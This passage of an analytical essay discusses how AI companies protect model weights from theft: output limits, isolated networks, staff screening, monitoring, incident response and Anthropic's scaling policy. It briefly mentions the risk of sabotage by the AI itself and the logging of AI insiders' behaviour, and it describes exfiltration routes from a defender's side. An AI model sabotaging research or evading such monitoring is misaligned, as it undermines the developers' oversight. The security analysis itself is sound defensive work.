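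The design relies on people being unable to carry much information in their heads or on paper. A densely printed page holds about 5,000 characters, or 5 KB, so 100 GB would fill 20 million pages. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the weak point is the search at the door. RAND warns that it may become harder to ensure that people carry no digital technology. Guards can ask visitors to leave their phones outside, but some visitors need a hearing aid or a pacemaker.

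Somebody could also hide a device in the room. SL3 calls for a thorough search for unauthorised devices regularly, such as once a month, so a device planted the day after a search might stay there for four weeks. At SL4, RAND calls for the company to remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines, seal USB ports with glue if necessary, and have enough guards and locks that one person, or two working together, can't reach the machines without further approval.

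Some results have to leave the room for the work there to be useful. At SL5, RAND recommends that this happen rarely and that several people review each transfer. The data should be encrypted and carried on a medium that is easy to destroy, such as an optical disc, and that can hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. No more than 50 GB should leave in a month.

For a 1 TB model, this is 600 GB a year, or 12 times what SL4 allows over network connections. The SL5 rule is stricter only because people check each disc. Its volume limit alone would let someone take out a 100 GB copy in two months. Reviewers may find it difficult to tell stolen weights from ordinary research data, since both can be long lists of numbers. A smaller monthly limit would make the company less dependent on reviewers.

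A setup mistake can also leave a network connected to the internet when the company believes it is isolated, as happened in an outside firm's tests of Anthropic's models. At SL4, RAND recommends running a program inside the protected area that constantly tries to contact an outside machine, so that the company finds out if a connection opens. A team of people should also look for routes that the program would miss.

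### Why a public service needs a different design

A research server can be slow because its users mostly need findings, but customers of a public service pay for the output itself, and there is a lot of it. RAND suggests, as an example of a limit for SL4, that the total data leaving over all connections in a year should be no more than 5% of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model, this is 50 GB, or 12.5 billion tokens at four bytes per token, which is a little over nine billion words.

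In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, which is about 133 billion tokens, or 530 GB. If one 1 TB model had produced all of it, the service would have reached its yearly limit in two and a quarter hours. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had several models, but even a model ten times as large would have reached its limit in less than a day. Use of such services has grown since then.

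Much smaller services would have the same problem. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's document, roughly 50,000 contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026 while working on training data. If a single 1 TB model had answered them all, the limit would have allowed about 94 tokens, or 70 words, per answer, with nothing left for customers.

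This may explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not get in the way of legitimate use, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. RAND doesn't report which systems each side had in mind, but each would be right about a different kind of system. A research server can have a limit so low that a theft would take years, but a public service with the traffic Altman described needs one so high that 100 GB could leave in under five hours, which would give very little protection. RAND presents the 5% only as an example and says the right figure needs more research.

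A company that serves customers from many data centres, each with its own copy of the weights, has to set one limit for all the copies together, or lower the limit at each site as it adds more. Otherwise, someone with access to all the sites could take a different part of the model from each. With 20 sites and a limit of 5% a year at each, the total would reach the size of the full weights within a year.

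Compression helps a little, because text shrinks much more than weights do. A company that compresses its model's answers before they leave the protected area can set a lower limit on outgoing data without sending less text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* recommends this, but it would not be enough for a large service. To fit the traffic Altman described into 50 GB a year, the company would have to make the text about 3,900 times smaller.

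The same paper outlines a more radical design in which customers interact only with a weaker model. That model writes the full answer, and the strongest model helps it by exchanging short questions and answers over a tightly limited connection. The company could then keep the strongest model's weights behind a strict limit and protect the weaker model less heavily, but customers would get text written by the weaker model. This might be fine for a factual question that depends on one or two hints, but much less so for a long program that only the strongest model could write.

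For most public services, the first design is a better basis, because customers need only one function and the company can check its output. A thief who has got into the servers might try to hide pieces of the weights in traffic that looks like ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outgoing answers really come from the model, along with limiting output and allowing messages to leave only in reply to an outside request. An insider would then need an outside account to request the data, so the paper also recommends verifying users' identities.

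Checking answers uses computing power that the company could otherwise sell, and it is less certain to work than a physical limit. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists monitoring for hidden data as an addition to limited bandwidth, which still works if the monitoring fails. A busy public service cannot set its bandwidth cap low enough to protect the weights without monitoring, so it has to rely more on its checks and on keeping people away from the servers.

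An output limit suits research better than reviewed functions do, because research traffic is small enough for a strict limit and researchers' code changes too often for anyone to review every function. A company that used one design for both research and its public service would either greatly slow its research or leave the public service with an ineffective limit. Some research work, such as large-scale retraining, repeats the same steps, so reviewed functions may suit it better than an output limit.

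### Anthropic's output controls

Anthropic introduced "egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These controls limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. If an unusual amount starts to leave, security systems can block it. Anthropic described the controls as preliminary, and as more specific to protecting weights than its other measures, many of which follow common practice at security-conscious companies.

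Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems. It did not claim to have reached that point. Setting limits had already helped the company detect and respond to suspicious transfers, because it first had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also saw the limits as preparation for a possible later move to isolated networks.

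Anthropic's aim is more modest than RAND's. RAND's limit of 1% a year is supposed to make copying the weights pointless even if nobody notices. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its controls made copying multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", so somebody still has to detect it. The description gives no rate and would fit a limit of 10 GB a year or 100 GB a day, so outsiders cannot do the calculation in the table above for Anthropic. The company has a legitimate reason to keep the rate secret, because a thief who knew it could stay just below the level that sets off an alarm, but it could disclose the rate to an auditor.

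The limits have to work with other controls, since an employee who can first save the weights somewhere less protected may not need to send them over the internet. Anthropic therefore also blocks writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

The output limits were still on Anthropic's list of ten main controls in August 2026. rud.is reports that the published version of the document redacts the caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so a reader can't tell whether the output limits have exceptions. The document also says Anthropic expects protection to get harder as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies. The company has to control what leaves each new site that holds a copy of the weights.

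Anthropic has delayed its work on isolated networks. *Previous goals*, the company's archive of safety targets, describes a small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. Anthropic first planned to list the parts it would need and make an early cost estimate by 15 May 2026, then moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements.

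By October, Anthropic had the inventory, and it has begun to put those controls into its working systems. The prototypes it used to measure lost productivity did not focus on physical security, but an isolated room depends heavily on keeping devices out. The prototypes can therefore show how much productivity researchers would lose under this design, but not how well it would stop a theft.

The October update also describes a prototype check, built by Anthropic and running on its live service, that verifies that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also began to digitally sign all its internal token traffic, which has so far caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. The company's stated worry was that an attacker might alter or replace a model, rather than steal it. But if the check can also detect when someone has changed an answer on its way out, it would make it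 harder to hide stolen weights in customer traffic, where a strict output limit isn't practical.

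## Screening staff and detecting misuse

However well a company restricts access, a few people must still be able to copy the weights, and others must maintain the controls. The company can screen these people before hiring them and again later, and monitor how they use their access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) warns that many common personnel security practices have little empirical evidence behind them. Much of the existing evidence comes from espionage and theft in the US government, which differs from an AI company in its staff and legal powers.

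### What a background check can find

RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for background checks on all employees. Gekker and colleagues write that an ordinary commercial check covers little more than criminal records and past employment. They point to North Korean operatives who got IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. A records check may miss such an impostor, because the stolen identity can belong to a real person with a clean record. The employer also has to confirm that the candidate is that person, for example by meeting them and examining their documents.

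Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, all employees fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the most sensitive jobs, the company also interviews the candidate and their references. These checks can uncover an invented job, an undeclared business or a lie about a foreign employer. But the law limits which sources a private company can use, and the standard describes private vetting as inherently limited.

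A more basic limit of screening is that most insiders seem to turn against their employer after joining. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Defense Department. For 74 of them, it found no evidence that they had chosen a job in order to steal. Eric Lang, who directed the department's research centre on personnel security, writes in *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* that of more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War, all but one appear to have entered government service without harmful intentions. The two counts may differ partly because Jaros and colleagues counted turning down a promotion to keep access to secrets as choosing a job in order to steal.

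The two figures show that a clean background check is weak evidence of how someone will behave in three years, but they don't show that checks are useless. If checks turned away every planted agent, the only insiders left to convict would be people who changed later. Nobody knows how many would-be thieves the government rejected or deterred.

Personality tests are unlikely to fill the gap. When the same research centre, PERSEREC, examined whether the Defense Department should give psychological tests to more applicants, it looked at the evidence behind part of the Critical Pathway Model. This model explains insider attacks as a combination of personal traits, stress, worrying behaviour and organisational weaknesses. It describes how people became threats but does not predict who will become one.

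### Why most people a test flags are innocent

A hypothetical company has 2,000 staff, two of whom would leak the weights. Its screening test catches 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The table shows the average result across many such companies.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would leak | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Would not leak | 99.9 | 1,898.1 | 1,998 |
| Total | 101.5 | 1,898.5 | 2,000 |

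Fewer than 2% of the people the test flags are a threat, and one leaker in five passes it. Most flags are false because innocent staff far outnumber leakers. If the company dismissed everyone the test flagged, it would lose about 100 innocent people to remove one or two leakers, and give the rest of its staff a good reason to resent it.

A flagged employee is still about 16 times as likely to leak as the average employee, which justifies a closer look. If the company gave everyone it had flagged a second, equally accurate test with unrelated errors, about six people would fail both, and one in five of those would be a leaker. However, the two tests together would miss 36% of leakers, and in practice their errors are often related. If relatives abroad count against a candidate in both a questionnaire and an interview, the two will flag many of the same innocent people.

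The example favors the test by assuming a high rate of leakers, two in 2,000. Lang compares the 200 or so convicted spies with more than 20 million people who held clearances over the same period, or about one in 100,000, though the true rate must be higher because some spies are never caught. At one in 100,000, the test would flag roughly 6,250 people for every spy it caught. The example also favors the test by assuming the 80% and 5% figures. To measure them, a company would need to try the test on many confirmed leakers, and Lang considers espionage too rare for a valid predictive model.

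A flag should therefore start a fair inquiry, because an employer might misread the signs. In Lang's examples, someone with slurred speech may be drunk or have low blood sugar from diabetes, and someone who opens files outside their job may be stealing them or trying to understand the company better. An investigator needs to ask for the employee's explanation, check it, and clear the record quickly if it holds up. Lang recommends a team that includes human resources, security and clinical psychology, because many problems call for help instead of punishment. During the inquiry, the company can suspend the person's access to the weights without changing their pay or telling their colleagues why.

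### Access in steps and repeat screening

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts jobs into five tiers by how much access they give to the most sensitive models, with more restrictions on staff in higher tiers. An employee in the lowest tier signs an ordinary confidentiality agreement and accepts monitoring. From the third tier up, staff also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from the fourth they notify the company of their travel. The few people in the top tier, who look after the weights, accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. If someone has to start work before their vetting is complete, the company adds other safeguards until it is.

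Granting access in steps gives managers time to see how someone works and whether they follow rules. It also makes it harder to plant an agent, since whoever sent the agent may have to wait years for access. It won't stop a patient intelligence service, or someone who reaches the top tier honestly and later falls out with the company.

That is why people should be screened again. For employees with access to the weights or other sensitive systems, RAND proposes extensive screening every six months at SL3. The *SL5 Standard* sets longer intervals, from 18 months in the lowest tier to 13 months in the highest, although it is meant to defend against stronger attackers. It partly makes up for this with continuous monitoring, and it requires a new check when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern.

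Long gaps between checks can be dangerous. US officials with Top Secret clearances used to face a new investigation only every five years, with little scrutiny in between. According to Lang, some convicted spies said they had treated the gap as an opportunity, and some planned to leave the government before the next check.

A repeat check can reveal a new foreign business, an undeclared job, an arrest or a sudden debt. Debt may be a less useful warning sign than it seems. Money was the most common motive in the study by Jaros and colleagues, who recorded it for 40 of the 79 people whose motives they could identify. But only 21 of the 83 people in the study had shown any of the financial warning signs in the government's clearance guidelines. The researchers concluded that the thieves were mostly greedy, not short of money. A credit report is probably even less likely to reveal such a motive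 in a well-paid AI engineer.

Frequent screening also produces more false flags. If each check wrongly flags 5% of people and the errors are unrelated, an honest employee checked every six months for five years has a 40% chance of at least one false flag. If the errors come from something lasting, such as family abroad, the same people will face an inquiry every time. Checking all 2,000 staff every six months would produce about 200 false flags a year. Checking only the 170 people who could be allowed near the weights under RAND's SL3 limits would produce about 17, few enough to investigate each one properly.

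### Government clearances for AI researchers

Governments can look into things that private employers can't. Gekker and colleagues propose adapting US government vetting for people who handle weights, secret techniques or other sensitive work at AI companies. Investigators would examine finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. They might use a polygraph, and a false answer could have legal consequences beyond losing the job. The government could extend formal security clearances to AI researchers or run selected checks, such as searching for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance.

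Besides helping to catch spies, the proposal would let staff with clearances read classified warnings about who was trying to recruit them, and let their companies bid for classified contracts. The experts behind the agenda ranked it tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not include it in their top ten for importance.

One of the agenda's two main examples is Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, but the example is weaker now that he has been cleared of espionage. A security clearance at hiring would probably not have stopped his thefts, which began years later. A repeat check on foreign business ties might have worked better.

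Clearances have often failed to prevent theft. Jaros and colleagues knew the clearance status of 70 of their 83 offenders, and 53 of the 70 held a clearance when they began to take material. Cleared people have access to more that is worth stealing, so these figures don't show that they are more likely to steal. But a company shouldn't relax its other controls for staff who have a clearance.

The main objection is that screening could exclude foreign researchers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. US rules reserve security clearances for citizens, so a company that required one would exclude every researcher without citizenship, however trustworthy. The June 2026 restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 already shut out Anthropic's own foreign staff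 also, and officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees across the industry from frontier models.

Researchers who expect to be treated with suspicion can work elsewhere. China actively recruits them, and 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree there. A rule that drove such people away might protect one company's weights but give its rivals people who know how to train the next model. Gekker and colleagues accept that excessive restrictions could slow research, make a company too dependent on a few cleared people and put off talented recruits.

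Just Security proposes vetting staff by their job and conduct rather than their nationality. Most employees would face only simple checks. Those who test dangerous abilities in unreleased models would face more questions, and the few who could move raw weights would face the most. The proposal is modelled on US arms export rules, which let companies consider "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel, business interests and continuing contact with their citizens or agents. This is fairer than a ban, but it can still single people out by nationality, because an engineer from one of those countries who regularly phones her parents there has continuing contact with its citizens.

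Privacy is a further objection, and it affects security too. Lang reports that only about five people in every 100,000 are refused a US government clearance, or lose one, solely because of a psychological problem. But people who fear this outcome may avoid treatment or lie about it, so a check meant to find unreliable employees can leave some of them without help.

California law, which covers most of the leading US companies, gives candidates some protection by requiring an employer that hires an outside investigator to describe the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive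 details and give the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 already lists help with vetting as a form of support for AI companies. But a researcher could not answer a secret accusation, and when real spies are rare, most people flagged are not spies. An independent reviewer who can see the evidence would therefore need the power to overturn the recommendation.

Screening delays may become less of a problem. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how the US clearance agency uses AI for many small decisions and then passes the case to a person. Faster checks would spare recruits a long wait, but speed alone would not reduce false flags.

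Staff who see some of their colleagues treated as suspects may also trust the company less, and Martin and Mercer regard building trust within an organisation as one of the purposes of personnel security. Tailored checks seem justified for the small number of people who can copy the weights, provided that those people have a right of appeal. The case for putting every AI researcher through a government clearance is much weaker.

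### Logs and automated alerts

Once people have access, a company can record what they do with it. From SL2, RAND expects the company to record every sensitive interaction in a log that systems can add to but nobody can edit. At SL4, hardware protects the log, for example through a one-way connection to a separate network, so that even an administrator can't erase entries. Staff review a sample of the entries, and software checks for anomalies such as a jump in outgoing data or an unusually long connection. RAND also wants employees to know about the monitoring, because this may deter some who are tempted to misuse their access.

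Like screening, automated alerts produce far more false alarms than real ones, but on a larger scale. Suppose 170 people each carry out 200 logged actions on each of 250 working days, or 8.5 million actions a year. If the software wrongly raises an alert for one action in 1,000, the security team gets 8,500 false alerts a year, or 34 every working day. A thief whose actions set off five alerts would account for about one alert in 1,700. At ten minutes per alert, one analyst would spend nearly six hours a day on them. Almost all would be false, so the analyst would soon have little reason to check each one carefully, like a colleague who approves routine access requests.

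A company can make alerts more useful by making normal behaviour easier to define. At SL4, RAND wants every communication with the protected systems to fit one of a few well-understood uses, and anything else to raise an alert. This could work for a server with a restricted interface, which does only a few things, but RAND doubts it is feasible for all of a company's systems. Monitoring software should also add up each person's activity over time, because otherwise someone could copy a little every day without standing out.

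Another option is a honeypot, such as a fake weights file that triggers an alert when opened. Employees have no reason to open it, so false alerts should be rare, though a curious engineer might still cause one. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work. A well-informed insider may know where the real file is and never touch the fake.

Network logs also miss people who carry data out by hand. Of the 37 offenders for whom Jaros and colleagues had relevant information, only 10 had used technology such as email or fax to move their material. Most of the others walked out with it in a bag or under their clothes. Many of these cases predate modern networks, but a portable drive is still easy to carry, so logs can't replace disabled USB ports and searches at the door.

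AI could review far more activity than human analysts can. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2026) consider using it at nuclear sites, where it could run around the clock and link small signs from different systems. They also warn that there is little data on real insiders, and that such tools create risks to privacy and fairness, disrupt work and give attackers a new target. An intruder who broke into a system that monitors everyone near the weights could use it to work out whom to approach.

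An alert or a failed screening test can justify a temporary freeze on copying and a conversation with the employee. Dismissal requires evidence of what the person did, such as a matching file on their laptop.

### What colleagues notice

RAND supports its advice on staff reporting with a US Defense Department figure, originally from a study by Jaros and colleagues. In 32 of 83 cases (39%) in which an employee was convicted of taking material, people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest.

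The study covered everyone the researchers could find who had taken something belonging to the department, been arrested after 19 November 1985, and pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. It used only public information. In 23 of the 32 cases, somebody reported what they had seen; in the other nine, there was no sign of a report. Twenty-one of the 83 offenders had talked about what they were doing to someone other than an accomplice or handler, most often a friend or colleague. A setback at work, such as a demotion, contributed to 20 offenders' decisions to take material.

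The 39% could be too low, since public records leave out much of what colleagues knew. It is also based on worrying behaviour before the arrest, which isn't necessarily before the theft, and 11 of the offenders had been offending for more than ten years. A late report can still stop someone who passes on documents month after month, but it may not prevent the theft of model weights, because a thief needs to copy the file only once.

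The study also has no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how many innocent employees worried their colleagues. If colleagues at the imaginary company had concerns about 39% of leakers and 5% of everyone else, and reported them all, fewer than 1% of the people reported would be leakers. Most of the offenders whose occupation was known were in the armed forces, and Jaros and colleagues caution against applying the results to private companies. Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* gives a lower figure for banking and finance, where 27% of insiders had drawn the attention of a supervisor or colleague before the incident.

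Even so, colleagues can notice things no log contains, as when OpenAI's staff found the recorder in its conference room. According to Lang, people keep quiet because they don't want to inform on a friend or get someone fired, they fear retaliation, or they assume somebody else will speak up. Some don't know what to report or what will happen if they do. Even people who intend to report may not. In one experiment Lang cites, only 20% of the people who had said they would report sexual harassment did so, although it took just a click.

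A company can make reporting easier by giving staff a short list of what to report, naming the person who receives reports and explaining what that person does with them. Staff will be more willing to report a colleague who seems to be in trouble if colleagues who are reported usually get help. Reports of specific behaviour, such as making an unexplained copy of the weights or asking to borrow a badge, are more useful than reports that someone seems disloyal.

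### How monitoring can silence complaints

An employee preparing a safety complaint may look much like a thief in the logs, because both may search for documents outside their own project, save copies and talk to people outside the company. The *SL5 Standard* includes official US guidance that human resources records can help identify insider threats, since quarrels and a pattern of disgruntled behaviour have preceded some insider crimes. It also warns of serious privacy concerns and calls for lawyers to be involved. A company that treats criticism as a warning sign will investigate many critics for every leaker, and other employees will stop voicing criticism.

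A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate misuse of information from safety complaints. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" after they had accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company's stated reason was that they had mishandled confidential information. The company and the researchers could both be right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule and also be right about a danger. But even if the company enforced its rules fairly, other employees may conclude that complaining is risky.

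A protected channel lets people raise a concern without taking documents out of the company. The person who receives the concern should be outside the management chain it involves and should be able to examine the evidence on the company's own systems. The channel should also accept reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. The security team shouldn't search its logs to find out who complained. If it suspects the same person of copying weights, someone independent should confirm that the evidence doesn't rest on the complaint.

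Such a channel reduces both harms, though it won't stop someone who wants money. An employee with a serious concern has less reason to leak, and the company is more likely to hear about a problem while it can still fix it. The channel also makes investigations fairer, because an employee who ignored it and copied the weights has a much weaker excuse.

A company also has to act on the concerns raised through the channel. AsiaOne reports that, after years of internal warnings about security at OpenAI, some former employees were not surprised when the company disclosed the recorder. A company could set a deadline for answering each concern and allow the employee to contact an outside regulator if it misses the deadline. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a simple way to report any security risk to the leadership and an investigation of every report.

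### When someone leaves

An employee's departure is risky because they may want to take information to their next job. Lang (2018) said in a keynote address that 29% of deliberate insider attacks involved departing employees who stole information for later gain, 62% involved employees who wanted a second income from their employer's data, and 9% were sabotage. These figures cover insider attacks in general, so they are only a rough guide for AI companies.

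When someone resigns, the company should end their access to the weights that day, even if they work on other things for another month. When it dismisses someone, it should end their access as it gives them the news. This access includes badges, remote logins, security keys, shared passwords and any AI agents that still run with the person's permissions. The company also has to collect laptops and drives. Jaros and colleagues recommend having security staff on hand for dismissals and training managers to calm conflicts when they give bad news, since some offenders acted after a setback at work.

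An employee who plans to take something can copy it before giving notice, and closing their accounts on the last day won't undo that. When someone who had access to the weights leaves, the security team should review the previous few months of their logs. Doing this for everyone in that position avoids singling anyone out. The company can also ask where the person is going, though they may have good reasons not to say.

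### Responding to a suspected leak

A company that waits until after a leak to plan its response will waste hours it may not have. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked ready-made plans for AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness. RAND expects companies at SL2 and above to have a funded response team available at any hour. From SL3, it also expects at least one member of the security team to have direct experience of state-level attackers. People with that experience have mostly worked for governments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

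The company first has to suspend the accounts, keys and agents involved, and block large transfers out of the systems that hold the weights. If it doesn't know which account is responsible, it may have to stop all copying temporarily. Suspending someone's account at this stage is not a finding of guilt, because an outsider may have stolen their password.

The team then makes protected copies of login records, network traffic, badge entries and camera footage, because many systems delete old records automatically. Engineers may want to wipe an affected machine to get it working again, but that can destroy evidence of what data left and where it went. Somebody outside the suspect's team should handle the evidence and record each step, in case it is needed in court.

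The team next searches for other copies. It checks every location in its inventory, then looks for stray copies elsewhere, including in cloud accounts, partners' systems and public model-sharing sites. A digital fingerprint of the file will identify an exact copy, but a quantised copy has a different fingerprint, so the team also has to compare the weights themselves. If the developer gave clients watermarked copies, the mark may show whose copy leaked.

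The company also has to tell the authorities and its partners. RAND expects it to report even a suspected severe breach to law enforcement. Unlike an employer, police can get a warrant for a suspect's home or cloud account, and they may want to act before anyone confronts the suspect. If evidence might disappear, the company should call them within hours, while the other work continues. Partners need to know whether to suspend accounts or check their own copies.

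Rival companies may have the same weakness. Gekker and colleagues note that existing channels are not designed to pass reports of AI incidents between competing developers, so other companies may not hear of a weakness until it has caused another incident. A company could share how the leak happened without naming the employee or revealing anything about the model.

If the only known stolen copy is on one person's laptop, police may be able to seize it before it spreads, though nobody can be certain there are no others. Once the weights are public, the company can't recall them, as Meta found with LLaMA. The most useful work is then to find out what the model can do without its safeguards and warn the people it could harm. If it is good at finding software flaws, for example, the makers of widely used software need to know about the leak immediately so they can start fixing flaws before attackers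 use the model to find them.

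## Judging whether a company has done enough

A regulator, an insurer or a large client cannot watch a company's staff at work, so they have to judge its security from documents, tests and other people's reviews. They can first find out which insiders the company claims to stop and how many people have each kind of access. They can then ask what testers reached when they started from an employee's login, and who outside the company checked any of this. They should also compare the company's current security standard with earlier versions, because a company can meet its own standard by narrowing it. Anthropic is a good company to practise on because it publishes so much about its security. This also makes its gaps easier to find, so a long list of them does not mean it is less secure than a company that publishes nothing.

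### Which insiders the standard covers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the company's voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The ASL-3 security standard covers theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees", but a footnote limits the last group to basic insiders. The standard excludes state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders, who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights".

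Before May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its version history, Anthropic (2026) calls the May 2025 change a minor revision that amended a footnote, but after it the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to take the weights.

Anthropic explained the change by pointing to the two dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. The first was a model that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic thought the harm would come from large numbers of people using such a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's refusals, seemed more likely than theft to cause this, and only a few employees could steal the model. The second danger was a model that could do a junior AI researcher's job. In that case, Anthropic worried mostly about sabotage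 by the AI itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

The first part of this argument has a weakness. A single employee who posts the weights online gives the unguarded model to everyone with the hardware to run it. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, but it can't retrieve weights once they are public. Anthropic could answer that such a leak is very unlikely and that few people own suitable machines. Both may be true, but the likelihood of a leak depends on how many employees have access and how well the company controls them, which an outsider would have to ask about.

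RAND's SL3 covers insiders with significant access, so a company that meets ASL-3 as Anthropic defined it in 2025 has not claimed to meet SL3.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it matters whether the excluded "insiders" include those companies' staff. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued publicly that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka saw no reason to exclude teams at the three companies that host its weights. A senior executive at one of them could order such a team into a data centre and have the access logs altered. Habryka thought that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights. He pointed out that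 Anthropic had published a paper on the protections a data centre would need to prevent this, most of which were not yet standard.

Habryka did not think a theft was likely. He guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless either. He cared more about whether the policy meant anything, since outsiders can't hold a company to promises it interprets for itself.

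Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, he later added that the May 2025 revision dealt with the concern. This is not very reassuring, because applying a standard everywhere doesn't protect against people the standard excludes.

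Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, at first agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support a broad reading of "insider". He also doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft. At the current level of AI capability, he mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he didn't think theft by a cloud provider would add much to that risk.

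Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard. He and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. At an illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the combined yearly risk is 0.5% to 1% for 50 to 100 people and 18% to 26% for 2,000 to 3,000. These figures overstate the difference, because taking the weights would be much harder for a technician who can touch a server than for an engineer who can open them. Karnofsky thought Habryka's number was too high and that most of the people who met the definition worked at Anthropic.

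Karnofsky then explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people authorised to access the weights themselves. He had asked around and still wasn't sure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. On his reading, ASL-3 covers a provider's technician who has physical access to the machines but no authorisation to access the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but said that this wasn't his call and that he didn't know all the details.

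After that, the two mostly disagreed about facts. Habryka still doubted that the weights were safe from a provider's own staff. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, designed so that no Amazon employee can read customers' data, and to a review in which the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. The TEE.fail attack, which researchers had published a month earlier, supports him, though such an attack is harder to carry out secretly in a guarded data centre than in a laboratory.

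Habryka seems to be right about the wording. The footnote that defines insiders is attached to "internal employees", and the policy covers partners' data centres in a separate requirement. On the broadest reading, Anthropic could meet its standard even if a partner's staff could easily take the weights. An outsider should therefore ask how many people at each partner can reach the machines, as well as how many people Anthropic has authorised to open the weights.

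### The policy in force

Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the new text no longer defines basic or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. In it, the company commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic did not claim that those protections would stop people with access to the weights, so a commitment to maintain them does not add that claim.

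Version 3.4 covers insiders in more detail in its plans for models that can replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It recommends that the industry as a whole go much further. A developer should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use that access to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require restrictions that even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers could not get around.

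Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to these recommendations. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against pausing unilaterally, but it doesn't explain why the policy no longer specifies which employees the current controls should stop, since publishing that would not slow down any research.

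Two of the conditional commitments could turn the recommendations into obligations. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay its work until it has a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make such an argument, it will match their protections or delay its work. Both commitments require Anthropic to judge what its competitors are doing, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so.

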